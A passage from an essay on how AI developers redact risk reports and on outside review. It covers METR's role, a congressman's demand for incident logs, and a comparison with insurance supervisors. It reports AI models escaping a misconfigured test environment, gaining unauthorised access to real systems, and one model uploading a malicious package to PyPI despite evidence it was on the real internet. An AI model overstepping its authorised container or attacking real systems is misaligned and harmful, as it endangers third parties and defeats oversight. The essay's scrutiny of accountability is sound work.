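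The model objected to the removal of an incident that Anthropic could have described in abstract terms. It also wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It revealed that senior people had argued for and against raising the company's risk rating. Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair. The company added that, with more time, it would have been worth saying more about that section and the mechanism. The Next Web reports no similar concession about the removed incident.

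The model could search far more of Anthropic's records than METR has described seeing, but it is much less independent, since Anthropic trained it, decided what it could read, and chose to publish the result. Any bias would probably favour Anthropic, so the model's objection to the redaction is better evidence than its praise. But the objection doesn't show that the redaction was a pretext, because the incident may have involved a customer or a weakness that Anthropic hadn't fixed, and readers can't tell whether it did.

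Anthropic published other unflattering episodes in the same report. Thezvi's commentary lists some of them, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unrestricted agents working unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A company that redacted everything embarrassing would have removed those too, so an innocent explanation for the missing incident is somewhat more likely. However, a company could also publish several damaging episodes and withhold the worst.

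An outside reviewer could have settled most of this dispute without the incident being made public. The Trust can ask for a review of a single section, in public or in private, so it could have asked METR or someone else only whether an abstract description would have been safe. The Next Web reports that the Trust has not asked for an outside audit of these reports. Thezvi would "at minimum" request one next time, which seems a modest demand when a company's own reviewer has published an objection.

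The most serious failure described in the August report was that Anthropic's biological weapons filters hadn't run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Checking redactions wouldn't have uncovered this. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, but Anthropic now says it "did not consider" those platforms as a source of risk at the time, so it had nothing about them to redact. An outside expert might have asked which traffic the filters covered, but METR said it had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

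### A congressman asks for the logs

Elected politicians can also try to check what a company has withheld. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had reached the internet because a test environment run by a third party had been set up incorrectly. On 10 August, Greg Casar (2026), a member of the U.S. House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic asking for more information and complaining that it had not yet released the relevant logs.

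Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar responded on 2 September that the reply was insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs and, by his account, had not fully answered most of his questions. It had assured him that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior" in all three incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs.

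Withholding the logs raises the same problem as redacting part of a risk report, because Anthropic asked the public to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. It may have had good reasons, since a complete log might reveal how to attack a system or too much about the organisations affected. But Casar had also asked how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container (the closed environment it is supposed to stay in), and he said that Anthropic hadn't addressed the question. Those reasons don't apply to that number, since a count alone wouldn't help an attacker or identify a victim.

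On 26 August, OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident. Casar also asked Anthropic to commit to one of similar depth, including a complete timeline and METR's full findings. Anthropic had said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it was planning to work with METR on an independent review.

Anthropic later published the transcript of one incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The accompanying analysis was less comforting than Anthropic's August reply, which said, in the passage Casar quotes, that the model had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic now wrote that this claim appeared repeatedly in the model's reasoning, but that there was clear evidence the model was on the real internet and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When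 Anthropic changed the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still attacked.

The first account made it sound as if the model had been mistaken about where it was, while the second made it more plausible that the model would have gone ahead anyway. This difference shows why the logs were worth asking for, since publishing the transcript lets other researchers decide between the two accounts. The accounts don't show that Anthropic was hiding anything in August, because it said at the end of that month that it was still analysing the incidents. However, its reply had mentioned follow-up experiments, and Casar complained that it gave very little information about their results.

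Casar's letters also show how weak a request is without legal force. An individual member of Congress can't compel a company to hand over documents, so Casar could only set a deadline of 15 September and criticise Anthropic publicly if the company missed it. An insurer that ignored a similar request from its supervisor would risk much more than bad publicity.

### Whether review can replace permission

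Outside reviewers can judge a redaction at least as well as an insurance supervisor can, and they explain their judgments better. METR tests frontier models itself, so it can often tell whether a withheld training detail matters to a safety claim. It also publishes its reasoning, and has said that it would have labelled one passage differently and released part of another. Only the insurance authorities know how often they refuse permission to withhold information, and why.

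Reviewers of AI risk reports lack the power that insurance supervisors have. Anthropic's policy doesn't say what happens if a reviewer finds a redaction unjustified, so the company could publish the criticism and keep the redaction. An insurer has to publish the figure if its supervisor rejects its ground for withholding it. A supervisor can also insist on seeing the evidence, whereas METR sees only what a company agrees to show it. Even that happens only when the company or the Trust wants a review or the policy's narrow conditions apply.

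It also matters whether the review happens before publication. METR read drafts of the 2025 pilot report and improved it before it was published, which is fairly close to how an insurance supervisor's permission works. Its 2026 reviews came after publication, and readers of the February Risk Report had the wrong account of the survey for weeks before METR finished checking it. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but its policy doesn't require it to wait for their comments before publishing.

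A reviewer can therefore read the full report in the supervisor's place, but somebody else has to make sure that the review happens and that its findings are acted on. A public authority could receive every full report on the day of publication, choose the reviewer, and order the developer to publish or summarise any passage whose redaction the reviewer found unjustified. The reviewer would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill for future work, and so would have less reason to hold back objections. Illinois will provide part of this from 2028, when auditors get a legal right to read the unredacted text.

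Before any such law exists, developers and reviewers could make voluntary reviews more informative by announcing each one when it starts, so that a developer couldn't withdraw unnoticed. Reviewers could also publish how many redactions they contested and how many of those the developer insisted on keeping. Readers would learn much more from "We objected to nine redactions and the developer kept four" than from a statement that nothing important was missing, and the counts wouldn't reveal any secrets.
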